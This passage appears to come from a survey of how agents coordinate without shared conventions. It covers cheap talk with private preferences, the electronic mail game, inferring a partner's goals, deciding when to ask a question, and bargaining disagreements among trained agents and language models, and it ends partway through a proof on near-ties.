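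Communication takes fewer bits if the sender accepts some errors. With an error rate of ε, log₂ α + log₂(1/ε) + 1 extra bits are enough. For α = 1,000 and one error in a hundred, that is about 18 extra bits instead of 22. If the receiver can reply and say when it has heard enough, the number of extra bits falls to roughly log₂ α at most, or about 10 in this example.

Strangers with very different expectations can therefore communicate using only modestly longer messages if they share the dictionary, but they may not share it. *Coordination through ambiguous language* (Crescenzi, 2022) gives the example of a central banker who announces that interest rates will stay constant if growth is "sustained" and fall otherwise. Suppose growth is 2.5 percent. A firm that calls anything above 2 percent sustained expects constant rates, while one with a threshold of 3 percent expects a cut. Even if the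 firms agreed on what to do in each case, they follow different parts of the plan. A longer message helps only if it replaces the vague word with something both firms interpret the same way, such as a numerical threshold.

### Trying languages until one works

Two parties can communicate without a shared dictionary if one of them can tell when it is succeeding. Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan proved this in earlier work on universal semantic communication, which *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* (Juba and Sudan, 2011) reviews and extends. In their setting, a user wants help from a server, for example with a hard computation, but doesn't know which language the server responds to. The user goes through all possible protocols, meaning programs for conversing with a server, until one achieves the goal.

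This works with any helpful server, meaning one from which some user could get what it wants. The user must be able to check the result, or at least sense progress towards it. In the computational case, the right conversation also yields a proof of the answer, so the user can reject answers from failed attempts. The user never needs to know what the messages mean to the server.

If the shortest protocol that works takes k bits to describe, the number of search steps may grow as 2ᵏ. Juba and Sudan show that no universal method can avoid this, using the example of a server that sends only empty replies until it receives a k-bit password. A wrong password gives no hint about the right one, so the user can only keep guessing. At ten attempts per second, trying every 20-bit password takes about 29 hours, and trying every 40-bit password takes almost 3,500 years.

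A server designed to be understood would not require a random password, but it might still require an opening that its designer considers obvious, such as the standard first line of a PostScript file, which printers expect. Juba and Sudan therefore describe the server by a probability distribution Q over the user protocols it is intended to serve, and the user by a distribution P over the protocols it thinks a typical server would serve. Their agreement is the sum, over all protocols, of the smaller of the two probabilities. Suppose the user gives protocols A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the server's designer gives A, B and D probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Their agreement is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

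If the server works efficiently for the users it expects, the time the user needs grows only polynomially as the agreement shrinks. The user doesn't have to be certain about any one convention. If two experts propose different lists of natural protocols, the user can give each list half the probability, which slows it by only a constant factor.

This makes the approach practical for devices that are meant to be found, as when a USB driver quickly identifies whatever someone plugs in. But failed attempts must be quick and harmless as well as recognisable. This is true of a printer that can ignore a thousand malformed files, but not of two cars merging at speed, which have no time to try a thousand signals.

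### Why acknowledgements are never enough

Agents often have to act before they can see whether a message had its effect, so they ask for confirmation. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) describes two hikers, Agnes and Bertram, who climb a mountain by different routes. They have divided the equipment for a night at the top between their backpacks, and have agreed to meet at the base if the weather turns bad. Bertram sees a storm and texts Agnes to meet at the base, asking her to confirm because the network is unreliable. She does, but she can't tell whether her reply arrived. If it didn't, Bertram may go to the top so that she isn't there alone. He could confirm that he received her reply, but then he couldn't tell whether that message arrived.

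No number of messages can make them certain. Suppose some number were enough, and consider the smallest such number. The sender of the last message doesn't know whether it arrived. If it was lost, too few messages got through, and going to the base is unsafe. So the sender must still consider it unsafe, which contradicts the assumption.

Coordination can fail even if the hikers settle for good odds instead of certainty, as Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, *Rubinstein's Proof*, plan A is right with probability 0.51 and plan B with probability 0.49, and only Lizzi knows which is right. If B is right, her computer automatically sends Joanna a message. Joanna's computer acknowledges it, Lizzi's acknowledges the acknowledgement, and so on until a message gets lost, which happens to each message with probability 0.01.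 Each player earns 1 if both choose the right plan and 0 if both choose the wrong one. If they choose differently, the one who chose B loses 2 and the other gets 0.

1. If A is right, Lizzi sends nothing and chooses A.
2. If Joanna receives nothing, either A is right (probability 0.51) or B is right and the message got lost (0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). She is 99 percent sure of A and chooses it.
3. If Lizzi has sent a message and received no reply, she knows that B is right. Either her message got lost (0.01) or the reply did (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The first is slightly more likely, and in that case Joanna chooses A. Choosing B would therefore earn Lizzi less than ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −0.5 on average. She chooses A, which earns 0.
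4. If Joanna has received one message and her reply has brought no answer, she faces the same odds about Lizzi, so she chooses A too.

The same argument applies to any number of messages. Even after twenty have arrived, both players choose A, although both know that B is right. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on variations of the game, found that the result also holds with more realistic timing and with more than two players.

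The acknowledgements cause part of the trouble. If Joanna's computer could not reply, Lizzi would be 99 percent sure that her message had arrived. Joanna could then choose B whenever she received it, and choosing B would earn Lizzi 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97 on average. Once replies are possible, a missing reply makes it likely that the message never arrived. The argument also requires that a wrong choice of B loses more than a right one gains, and that each player expects the other to follow the whole chain. With these payoffs, Lizzi should choose B if she thinks the probability that Joanna will choose it is above two thirds.

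### How people act without common knowledge

Bolander and colleagues tested whether people follow such a chain. In their game, two coworkers arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only their own arrival time. They can meet for coffee in the canteen if both arrive before 9:00. Otherwise, both should go to their offices. Meeting for coffee is slightly better than both going to their offices, and the worst result by far is when one goes to the canteen and the other to the office.

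Someone who arrives at 8:50 must consider that the colleague may arrive at 9:00 and go to the office, so the canteen is risky. Someone who arrives at 8:40 must consider that the colleague may arrive at 8:50 and reason this way. The same reasoning applies to 8:30 and every earlier time. Both are completely safe only if they never go to the canteen.

The 680 people recruited online played up to ten rounds with a bonus that started at $10 and shrank after every round. Two players who always chose the office with full confidence would have kept $9.80 each, but players kept $2.36 on average, and only 46 of the 340 pairs finished all ten rounds with any bonus left. In this group and two groups totalling 122 students, people chose the canteen about 90 percent of the time when they arrived at 8:40 and about half the time when they arrived at 8:50. When one player arrived at 8:50, almost half the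 pairs made different choices. Players hardly changed their behaviour at these times as the rounds went on. They were asked afterwards from what time the canteen would be safe if they could agree on a time beforehand. Fewer than 4 percent answered that no such time exists.

The players lost so much from their mistake because of the stakes. Suppose both go to the canteen whenever they arrive before 9:00. Of the six equally likely pairs of neighbouring arrival times, four then lead to coffee together, one leads both to their offices, and one leads to a mismatch. This plan beats always choosing the office if the loss from a mismatch is less than four times the gain from a shared coffee. Ignoring the chain would therefore be sensible over an ordinary cup of coffee, but for fully confident players the loss was about 900 times the gain.

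Agreeing on an earlier cut-off would not make the plan safer, because any cut-off always falls between one pair of times. Strangers face a greater risk, since they may choose different cut-offs. If one goes to the canteen up to 8:50 and the other only up to 8:30, they miss each other in one case in three instead of one in six.

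## Finding out what a stranger wants

An agent may understand a stranger's message and still have reason to doubt it. For example, two scheduling assistants from different companies may each exaggerate how much its user cares whether a meeting falls on Tuesday or Thursday. In *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, Heller and Kuzmics (2020) worked out what such agents can still learn from each other through cheap talk.

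### A model of private preferences

In the model, Thursday is worth u to an agent and Tuesday is worth 1 − u, where u is between 0 and 1 and known only to that agent. An agent with a u of 0.9 strongly prefers Thursday, while one with a u of 0.55 only slightly prefers it. If the two agents choose different days, both get nothing. Before choosing, they can exchange messages that are not binding and do not directly affect what either agent gets.

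Suppose every value of u is equally likely and the two agents' values are independent. An agent's favourite day is then worth 0.75 to it on average, and the agents share a favourite half the time. The table shows the average payoff per agent under four rules.

| Rule | When they share a favourite | When they don't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each chooses its favourite in silence | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |
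| Both always choose Tuesday | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| They state their favourites and use a fallback norm | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| They choose the day with the higher total value | 0.75 | 0.583 | 0.667 |

A fallback norm is a rule that picks the outcome when the two agents want different ones, such as "take the earlier day". One agent then gets its favourite day, worth 0.75 on average, and the other gets a day worth 0.25 on average. The last rule does better because it picks the day favoured by the agent with the stronger preference. In a disagreement, the stronger preference exceeds the weaker by 1/6 on average, which adds 1/12 to each agent's average payoff.

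The first three results depend only on m, the average value of an agent's favourite. If neither day is more popular than the other, the three rules earn m/2, 1/2 and m/2 + 1/4. Heller and Kuzmics give an example with a different spread of preferences, in which the payoffs are 7/20, 1/2 and 3/5. These match the formulas for m = 0.7.

The third rule works because no agent gains by lying about its favourite. Suppose the norm is "Tuesday unless both name Thursday", and the partner names Thursday with probability γ. An agent that names Tuesday gets 1 − u for certain. Naming Thursday changes its expected payoff by γ(2u − 1), which is positive only if it prefers Thursday. This holds for any γ above zero, so the agent doesn't need to know how often strangers prefer Thursday. However, both agents must share the same fallback norm, because otherwise every disagreement ends in a mismatch.

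A fixed norm favours one kind of agent. An agent with a u of 0.9 earns 0.5 on average if Tuesday is the fallback and 0.9 if Thursday is. A fair coin toss would give it 0.7. To simulate one, each agent adds a random 0 or 1 to its message, and both send at the same moment. If they disagree about the day, they take Tuesday when the digits are equal and Thursday when they differ. As long as one agent picks its digit at random, the other cannot influence the result. The average payoff across all agents is still 0.625.

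### Why agents reveal a favourite but not its strength

Heller and Kuzmics look for communication-proof equilibria. An equilibrium is communication-proof if, after the agents exchange messages, another chance to talk would not let them move together to an equilibrium that is better for at least one of them and worse for neither. This condition suits sophisticated agents, who would keep talking as long as both could gain.

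Communication-proof equilibria in this game have three defining properties. The agents choose the day they both prefer if there is one, they never choose different days, and their messages convey only which day each prefers. The first two hold because agents about to choose a day that neither wants, or different days, would both gain from talking more.

The third property follows from the second. If the agents always match, a message affects its sender only by changing the probability q that they meet on Tuesday. The sender's expected payoff is

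q(1 − u) + (1 − q)u = u + q(1 − 2u).

Every agent with a u below one half wants q to be as high as possible, whether its u is 0.1 or 0.45, so they all send whatever message makes Tuesday most likely, and the partner cannot tell them apart.

Numerical reports don't help. Suppose each agent reports its u, and they meet on Thursday if the reports add up to more than 1. With an honest partner, an agent that reports r gets Thursday with probability r. If its true u is 0.6, it earns 0.52 on average by reporting 0.6 and 0.60 by reporting 1. Every agent has the same incentive to exaggerate, so soon they all report either 0 or 1. When one reports 0 and the other reports 1, the sum is exactly 1, and they again need a fallback norm.

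### What honesty about strength costs

Agents will admit to a weak preference if exaggerating it is risky. *Online Appendices to Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (Heller and Kuzmics, 2019) describes an equilibrium with an extra message that means "I care a great deal". If only one agent sends it, they meet on that agent's favourite day. If both send it, each goes on its own favourite day, so they miss each other when their favourites differ.

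When all values of u are equally likely, agents send the extra message if their u is below 0.25 or above 0.75. The average payoff is then about 0.594, lower than the 0.625 from a plain fallback norm, because the mismatches reduce payoffs by more than the information raises them. The extra message can help in other populations. For example, it raises the average payoff from 0.55 to 0.58 if one agent in ten cares only about Tuesday, one in ten cares only about Thursday, and the rest are almost indifferent.

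This equilibrium is not communication-proof, because two agents that have both sent the extra message would do better to talk again and toss a coin than to risk failing to coordinate. But if agents expect to settle conflicts this way, exaggerating is no longer risky and they all do it. Agents that are good at repairing disagreements therefore have more trouble learning how much a partner cares.

*Information revelation and coordination using cheap talk in a game* (Ganguly and Ray, 2023) studies a game in which two agents know that they want different outcomes, but not how strongly the other prefers its own. Each agent's favourite outcome is worth 1 to it. Suppose the other outcome is worth 0.8 to a flexible agent and 0.2 to a stubborn one. If both are honest about their type, a flexible agent gives way to a stubborn one. When both are the same type, nothing determines which should give way,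 so each randomly insists or gives way. Two stubborn agents each insist with probability 5/6 and fail to coordinate 72 percent of the time.

With these numbers, honesty is an equilibrium only if flexible agents make up between about 6 and 19 percent of the population. If there are more, a flexible agent does better by claiming to be stubborn, because the chance of meeting another flexible agent, which would then give way, outweighs the risk of clashing with a stubborn one. If there are fewer, a stubborn agent does better by claiming to be flexible, because accepting 0.2 is better than clashing with another stubborn agent, which yields 1/6 on average. Ganguly and Ray also show that full honesty is impossible if the agents speak in turn, because once the first has admitted to being flexible, the second can claim to be stubborn without risking a clash.

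Farrell (1987) had found a related limit earlier in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, which considers firms that might enter a market with room for only one. Talking helps the firms coordinate, but never completely if their interests conflict even slightly. Like the two Waymos at the narrow passage, the firms are alike but must end up in different roles, and "the firm that enters" doesn't identify one of them until something distinguishes them. The assistants have an easier task because "Tuesday" means the same day to both, so they can make it the default.

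Banks and Calvert (1992), in *A Battle-of-the-Sexes Game with Incomplete Information*, described the conflict between coordinating and favouring the player with more at stake, and worked out when players need a mediator to balance these aims as well as possible. A mediator could take reports in private and recommend a day. It would not need the power to enforce this, since an agent that turns up alone gets nothing. But even a mediator cannot learn how strong the preferences are if it always brings the two sides together, because the formula for q applies to its recommendations too.

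People are more honest than these models predict. *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025) found that players of a game like Ganguly and Ray's told the truth about their type roughly 80 percent of the time. They were about as truthful when only one player could talk, although Ganguly and Ray had proved that one-way talk supports no meaningful honest equilibrium. Players also earned more with one-way than with two-way talk. *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (1989) reports a similar advantage in an experiment where players announced what they planned to do. One-way talk gives the players different roles, which offers an obvious way to settle who leads. Strangers would still need to know which of them should speak, and an AI agent trained only to maximise its own payoff may not share people's reluctance to lie.

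### Why one action fits several preferences

An assistant's choices can reveal preferences that its statements conceal, but only if choosing carries a penalty. An assistant that picks Thursday without penalty, knowing that its partner will follow, could have any u above 0.5, so the choice reveals no more than a non-binding statement would. Suppose instead that picking Thursday carries a penalty of 0.4. The assistant will pick it only if the gain, 2u − 1, is more than 0.4, which means that u is above 0.7. If it declines, u is at most 0.7. A series of choices with different penalties would locate u more precisely, although each penalty the assistant incurs reduces what it gains from the meeting.

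The same action can also serve different goals. A car that backs towards a gap may be making way, or its passenger may want to get out there. If it would back up 90 percent of the time in either case, seeing it do so doesn't help the observer tell which goal it has. A second clue may help. Suppose a car stopping for a passenger flashes its hazard lights 80 percent of the time, and one making way does so 20 percent of the time. If both goals were equally likely at first and the lights stay off, the probability that the car is making way rises to 80 percent.

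Inferring goals from behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for the behaviour that maximises it. The inverse problem starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward that explains it, and it has infinitely many solutions. Doubling all rewards, for example, leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so an observer cannot tell from behaviour how much an agent cares unless there is something to compare it with.

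### Requests made by moving a token

Gnomes at Night is a cooperative board game in which each player must work out what help the other needs. Two players move one token through a maze to reach a treasure. They see different walls, and each can move the token only along paths open on their own side. A player who gets stuck needs the other to move it past the obstacle. Both benefit equally from finding the treasure, so neither has a reason to mislead the other.

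*Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication* (Chen, Fried and Topcu, 2024) tested how much conversation helps in a game where only one player can see the treasure. The study recruited 150 people to play five rounds with another person, a talking agent or the same agent without speech. The talking agent used GPT-3.5 to turn each message into a simple intent, such as a request to move right or a refusal. When its planner rated several moves as equally good, the agent chose the one its partner had asked for. It also remembered which moves its partner had refused in each square.

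People needed fewer turns with the talking agent than with the mute one in four of the five rounds. The exception was a round in which a long wall blocked the way to the treasure. In that round, pairs of people did much better than either kind of mixed pair, probably because the maze required a plan of many moves and the agent could discuss only the next one. The agent sent about 17.6 messages on average, and its human partner sent 9.2. In pairs of people, each player sent about 7.3. The agent recorded some walls that did not exist, perhaps because people made mistakes or GPT-3.5 misread their messages. In a separate test, the model identified the intent behind a snippet of conversation 74 percent of the time.

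Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Coordinate without Communication under Incomplete Information*, had two programs, a seeker and a helper, coordinate without language. Only the seeker knew where the treasure was. The helper assumed that a seeker who needed no help would take the shortest route, so it treated any detour as a request for help. It worked out the shortest path between the squares the seeker had visited and removed that path from the seeker's moves. Four small pattern recognisers, one for each direction, then used what was left to determine which move the seeker wanted.

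The researchers tested the helper on 50 combinations of maze and treasure in each of two maze sizes, with 100 trials per combination. The helper raised the success rate by 61.5 percent in the smaller mazes and 72.8 percent in the larger ones, compared with a helper that guessed. Its success rate was within 4 to 7 percent of that of a helper the seeker could instruct directly, though the pair needed more steps because of the detours. The seeker also formed fewer false beliefs. When a helper failed to make the requested move, the seeker assumed a wall was in the way. In the smaller mazes, 32 percent of the walls it remembered were wrong with the guessing helper, compared with 14 percent with the helper that read detours.

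These programs were not complete strangers, however. The helper had learned the seeker's code from 100 of its recorded routes, with the seeker confirming or rejecting its guesses during training. A new partner could work out from the situation that a detour means something, but it would have to learn the code to know that one wiggle means "go up" and another means "go left".

In a third study, *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), both players can see the treasure, and the agent has to find out which moves its partner can make. It relies on the partner's actions because messages had misled the earlier agent. For each square and direction, the agent keeps two running totals, α for evidence that the path is open and β for evidence that it is closed. Both start at 1, and the estimated probability that the path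 is open is α/(α + β). If the partner moves right, α for "right" rises by a large amount, and β for the other directions rises by a small one. The amounts differ because a move proves that a path is open, while a partner may choose not to take an open path.

For example, if the small amount is 0.2, the researchers' formula sets the large one at about 2.95. After one move to the right, the estimate for "right" goes from 50 to 80 percent, and the estimates for the other directions fall only to 45 percent. An agent that infers preferences should be equally careful, because a partner may like an outcome it never had the option to choose.

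The players could also mark a series of squares they wanted the other player to visit, and the agent's planner gave a bonus to moves that followed the marked route. In a study with human partners, this agent's success rate was 5.56 percent higher than that of an agent that handled single-step requests, and 18.52 percent higher than that of a program that followed the shortest path. People also found it less frustrating to play with.

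### Partners with unknown rewards

In the maze, the agent knew that its partner wanted the treasure. The agents in *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) have to infer what counts as success for their partners. In one test, they fought battles in the video game StarCraft alongside units that another program controlled. The partner might care about keeping its own side healthy, damaging the enemy or some mixture of the two.

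Before meeting a real partner, the agents train with simulated partners that have many mixtures of goals, and learn how best to support each one. During a battle, they compare the real partner's actions with recorded examples from partners whose goals they know. They assign a higher probability to mixtures that led to similar actions in similar situations. They then act on the average of the mixtures, weighted by probability, without retraining.

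Using the average can be better than using the most likely mixture. Suppose the partner cares only about health with probability 0.6 and only about damage with probability 0.4. One move preserves 4 points of health and another does 10 points of damage. An agent that acts on the most likely goal chooses the first move, which is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 to the partner on average, but an agent that uses the average chooses the second, which is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4.

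On one StarCraft map, Zhang and colleagues paired their agents with 11 kinds of partner and measured how well each team achieved the partner's goals. Their agents averaged 2.31. The best agents with a fixed style of play averaged 2.07, and the best agents that trained on many goals but did not infer their partner's goals averaged 1.80. Zhang's agents scored highest with nine of the 11 partners. Their largest lead was with a partner that mixed cautious and balanced play, where they scored 1.98 and the best rival scored 1.21. In a simpler chasing game where partners changed their goals every 20 rounds of training or play, the agents adjusted within 5 to 10 rounds.

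In StarCraft, the researchers had already narrowed the partner's possible goals to health and damage, so the agents only had to estimate how much the partner cared about each. They would have had more trouble with a partner that wanted, say, to protect one particular unit. Their task was also easier because they had no goals that conflicted with the partner's, so the partner had no reason to disguise what it wanted.

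### When a question is worth asking

Watching a partner takes time, and its intentions may become clear only after the agent has had to commit itself. Sarratt and Jhala (2016), in *Policy Communication for Coordination with Unknown Teammates*, proposed a way to decide when to ask instead. The agent first estimates the probability Pr(a | s) that its teammate will take each action a in situation s. For each possible answer, it then compares the value V of the plan it would adopt after hearing the answer with that of its current plan. The question is worth

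U(s) = Σₐ Pr(a | s) · [V(new plan | a) − V(current plan | a)],

and the agent asks only if this is more than the question costs.

Suppose a robot is fetching a tool for a worker who needs a wrench with probability 0.6 and a drill with probability 0.4, and bringing the wrong tool wastes 10 steps. Without asking, the robot would bring the wrench. Asking therefore saves 10 steps if the worker needs the drill and none otherwise, an average of 0.4 × 10 = 4 steps. If the robot were 95 percent sure of the wrench, asking would save an average of only half a step. The same calculation applies to Row, the researcher who did not know which problem Column preferred. Row expects 0.5 from its best guess and 1 if it knows what Column will pick, so asking is worth 0.5.

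Sarratt and Jhala tested the method in a maze where two agents had to corner one of four fleeing targets. The teammate sometimes switched targets and made a random move 10 percent of the time. The asking agent's most valuable questions were often about moves in the near future and about junctions, where it could not predict which way the teammate would turn. Over 100 games with the same teammate, it asked less, although the trend was weak (correlation −0.34). Some questions remained useful because an inconsistent teammate stays unpredictable even with more experience.

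The method evaluates each question separately, so it can miss two questions that are useful only together. It also can't reveal possibilities that the agent has wrongly ruled out. An agent that is certain its teammate will turn left assigns no value to asking, even if that belief is wrong.

The timing and wording of a question matter too. Macke, Mirsky and Stone (2020), in *Query Content in Sequential One-shot Multi-Agent Limited Inquiries*, studied a robot that must bring a tool to whichever workstation a worker is heading for. The robot can ask whether the worker's goal is in a certain group of stations. In one example, the robot needs five steps to reach the toolbox and doesn't have to choose a tool before then, so asking earlier has no advantage. By the time it arrives, the worker has reached or passed the third station, so the robot no longer needs to ask about that one.

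A good question distinguishes between goals that require different actions. If the tool for station 1 is in one box and the tools for stations 2 and 3 are in another, the robot should ask about station 1, because it will then know which box to open whether the answer is yes or no. If it asks about station 2 and the answer is no, the goal could still be station 1 or 3, so it doesn't know which box to open.

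Macke and colleagues score a question by taking every pair of goals that it separates and adding up both goals' probabilities, counting only pairs that matter for the robot's next action. If three such goals have probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, asking about the first scores 0.99 + 0.99 = 1.98, and asking about the second scores 0.99 + 0.02 = 1.01. The robot then subtracts a penalty for each station named in the question.

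They tested several ways of choosing questions on a large grid with 100 stations and five toolboxes. Each question carried a penalty of half a step, plus up to another half for each station it listed. A question listing 50 stations could therefore add 25.5 steps, more than it was likely to save. A robot using the method that accounted for these penalties never did significantly worse than one that asked nothing, while the other methods became much less efficient as the penalty for long questions grew.

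Macke and colleagues assume that the worker answers truthfully, which is reasonable for someone waiting for a tool. The two scheduling assistants can trust each other's answers about which day they prefer, provided they share a fallback norm. If they would otherwise always meet on Tuesday, exchanging these answers raises their average payoff from 0.5 to 0.625, so the exchange is worthwhile if it takes less than 0.125 off each assistant's payoff. Asking how much the day matters could add at most another 0.042, and only if both answered honestly.

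## When each side has its own rule for settling disagreement

Suppose the two scheduling assistants learn exactly what each day is worth to the other. Thursday is worth 4 to the first assistant and 1 to the second, Tuesday is worth 2 to each, and both get nothing if they choose different days. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a game with these payoffs to show that such agents can still fail to coordinate, because there are several reasonable rules for settling a disagreement.

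| Plan | First assistant | Second assistant | Total | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Thursday | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Tuesday | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A shared fair coin picks the day | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

An assistant that maximises the total chooses Thursday, and one that equalises gains chooses Tuesday. The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, maximises the product of what each side gains compared with having no agreement. If they meet on Thursday with probability p, the product is (2 + 2p)(2 − p), which is highest when p is one half, so the Nash solution is to toss the coin. If the first assistant maximises the total and the second equalises gains, they choose different days and get nothing, which is the worst result under all three rules.

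The assistants can't easily agree on the best rule either, because each rule has a weakness that another avoids. Maximising the total and equalising gains both require a common scale. If the second assistant used units a third the size, Thursday would be worth 3 to it and Tuesday 6, and Tuesday would have the higher total, 8 to 7. The Nash solution would still be the coin toss, because it doesn't depend on the units, but under it an agent can end up worse off when more options become available.

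The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got, while the Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Suppose two agents share 12 hours on a machine, and the second has only 6 hours of work. The Nash solution gives each agent 6 hours. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them 8 and 4, two thirds of each agent's maximum. If the second agent had 12 hours of work, the Kalai-Smorodinsky split would change to 6 and 6, even though that split was available before. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses these two rules to show how cooperation can fail even when all payoffs are known. In this example, if the first agent claims 8 hours under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and the second claims 6 under the Nash solution, their claims total 14 hours when only 12 are available.

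Some demands are unreasonable under any impartial rule, meaning one that ignores which agent is which. For example, Stastny and colleagues describe a choice between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), where no impartial rule favours the second option. If the options are mirror images, such as (3, 2) and (2, 3), choosing between them with a shared fair coin is acceptable under every impartial rule. The difficult cases are lopsided ones, like the choice between Thursday and Tuesday.

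### Trained agents with different rules

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them in four games. Two games had one obvious cooperative outcome, and the other two were lopsided bargaining problems. Each agent knew its partner's rewards. In the main method, each agent learned a cooperative strategy that followed a rule chosen by its developer, and a punishment strategy that it switched to when its partner stopped cooperating. The rule was to maximise either the total reward or the total reward minus a penalty for inequality.

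Separately trained agents usually cooperated in the games with one obvious outcome. In the bargaining problems, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they followed the same rule, and much worse if they followed different rules. The researchers also tried a training method with no explicit rule. In a repeated version of the Thursday and Tuesday game, separate training runs settled on different outcomes, and agents from different runs failed to coordinate when paired. An agent can therefore acquire a rule its developer never chose.

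In the second bargaining problem, a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. They can take some coins only by stepping on them together, which produces the largest total but benefits one agent more. Each agent can take other coins alone. An agent that cares about inequality expects the disadvantaged agent to take coins alone sometimes, but an agent that maximises the total treats this as a betrayal and punishes it. In the table, 0 means cooperation failed, and 1 is the best possible result under one of the rules.

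| First agent accepts | Second agent accepts the total | Second agent accepts reduced inequality | Second agent accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Reduced inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with different rules scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 in the reverse. Each agent probably followed a rule that favoured itself in the first arrangement and its partner in the second. Favouring each other would not help the scheduling assistants, though, because if each chose the other's favourite day, they would pick different days.

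### The risk of being flexible

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose letting an agent accept several rules, as shown in the last row and column. If its partner seems to be following a different rule, the agent picks again at random from its own list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the rules it accepts. In the experiments, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no rule in common.

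However, a stubborn assistant can take advantage of a flexible one. If the first assistant insists on Thursday and the second is flexible, they earn 4 and 1. If the second insists on Tuesday and the first is flexible, they earn 2 each. Two flexible assistants choose each day about equally often, earning 3 and 1.5 on average, and two stubborn ones earn nothing. With these payoffs, either assistant does better by insisting if more than two thirds of its potential partners are flexible. The incentive not to adopt the remedy therefore grows as more developers adopt it.

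Stastny and colleagues prove that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. If two agents follow strategies that are in equilibrium under different rules, each can get at most the smaller of the amounts the two rules would give it. For the assistants, these limits are 2 and 1. An agent that does better against partners with other rules must be exploitable.

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky suggests that an agent accept a deal it considers unfair only if its partner also gets less than it would from a fair one. Suppose the agent thinks a fair deal gives each side a payoff of 12, while its partner thinks the agent should get 11 and the partner 13. Without a deal, both get 8. If the agent accepts the partner's split, it rewards partners for demanding more. But it can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for the partner, because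 the partner would have done better with 12 each. The partner can accept this deal too, because the agent gets less than the 11 that the partner considers fair.

This compromise wastes some of the possible gains. One reply to the post proposes giving each side exactly what the other considers fair for it, which here would be 11 and 12. Another objects that the partner could then lower the agent's share, at no loss to itself, by changing its idea of fairness. Yudkowsky's version discourages this by making the partner lose something too. It still requires each agent to have an idea of what is fair, and Yudkowsky leaves open where that comes from.

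Bargaining in stages may also help two sides with different rules reach agreement. According to *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024), van Damme showed in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986) that such players can converge on the Nash solution under certain conditions related to risk aversion. The two sides would still have to agree on how to bargain.

### Which rules language models follow

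The rule language models use to divide things depends on how the question is asked. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models from 2024 to divide goods fairly among people who valued them differently. The models rarely chose the most equal division, which people often preferred. But when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to select the fairest division from a list, they consistently chose the most equal one. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that giving models a list of options changed their choices, but towards the largest total. Those models had to select the solution they preferred rather than the fairest one, which may explain the difference.

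In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told models that they had received a share of a pirate treasure, and examined the reasoning of three of the models. When these models could see everyone's shares and had to say whether their own was acceptable, they considered whether it was proportional or whether another pirate had done better. When asked whether they wanted to swap, they reasoned about their own gain. Two assistants built on the same model might therefore follow different rules if their developers worded the instructions differently.

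Models from different developers also divide things differently. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok were each consistent in how they divided social budgets, but differed from one another, mainly in how much they concentrated the money.

Different leanings don't necessarily prevent agreement when models can talk. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) paired GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max in 1,440 price negotiations, and every one ended in a deal. Each pairing achieved more than 95 percent of the possible joint gain, though the split was often very uneven. Buyers and sellers can adjust a price until both accept it, whereas the assistants have only two days to choose from. Agreement can also come from one side giving in too easily. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) warns that people may bargain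 more aggressively once they notice how readily models concede.

Models sometimes settle on an equal split without finding out what each side needs. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), both agents requested the same amount of a shared resource in 12.5 percent of rounds. Nearly half of these rounds had a suboptimal outcome, because the agents' projects had different needs.

### Near-ties and shared randomness

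Two agents that follow the same rule can still fail to coordinate if they estimate the payoffs slightly differently. *Buridan's ass in coordination games*, an online post, proves this with a simple game. If both players choose X, each gets 1. If both choose Y, each gets u, a number between 0 and 2. If they choose differently, they get nothing. Each player sees only its own estimate of u, which may be slightly off, and they can't talk after seeing their estimates. If both follow the obvious rule of choosing Y when their estimate is above 1 and X otherwise, they choose differently half the time when u is exactly 1, because each estimate is then equally likely to be above or below 1.

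No other plan in which they choose independently avoids the problem. As u changes gradually, so does the range of estimates a player might see. The first player's probability of choosing Y therefore can't jump from one value to another, which leaves three possibilities:

- If the probability is at least one half when u is 0, the players earn at most 0.5 on average there, although they could earn 1.
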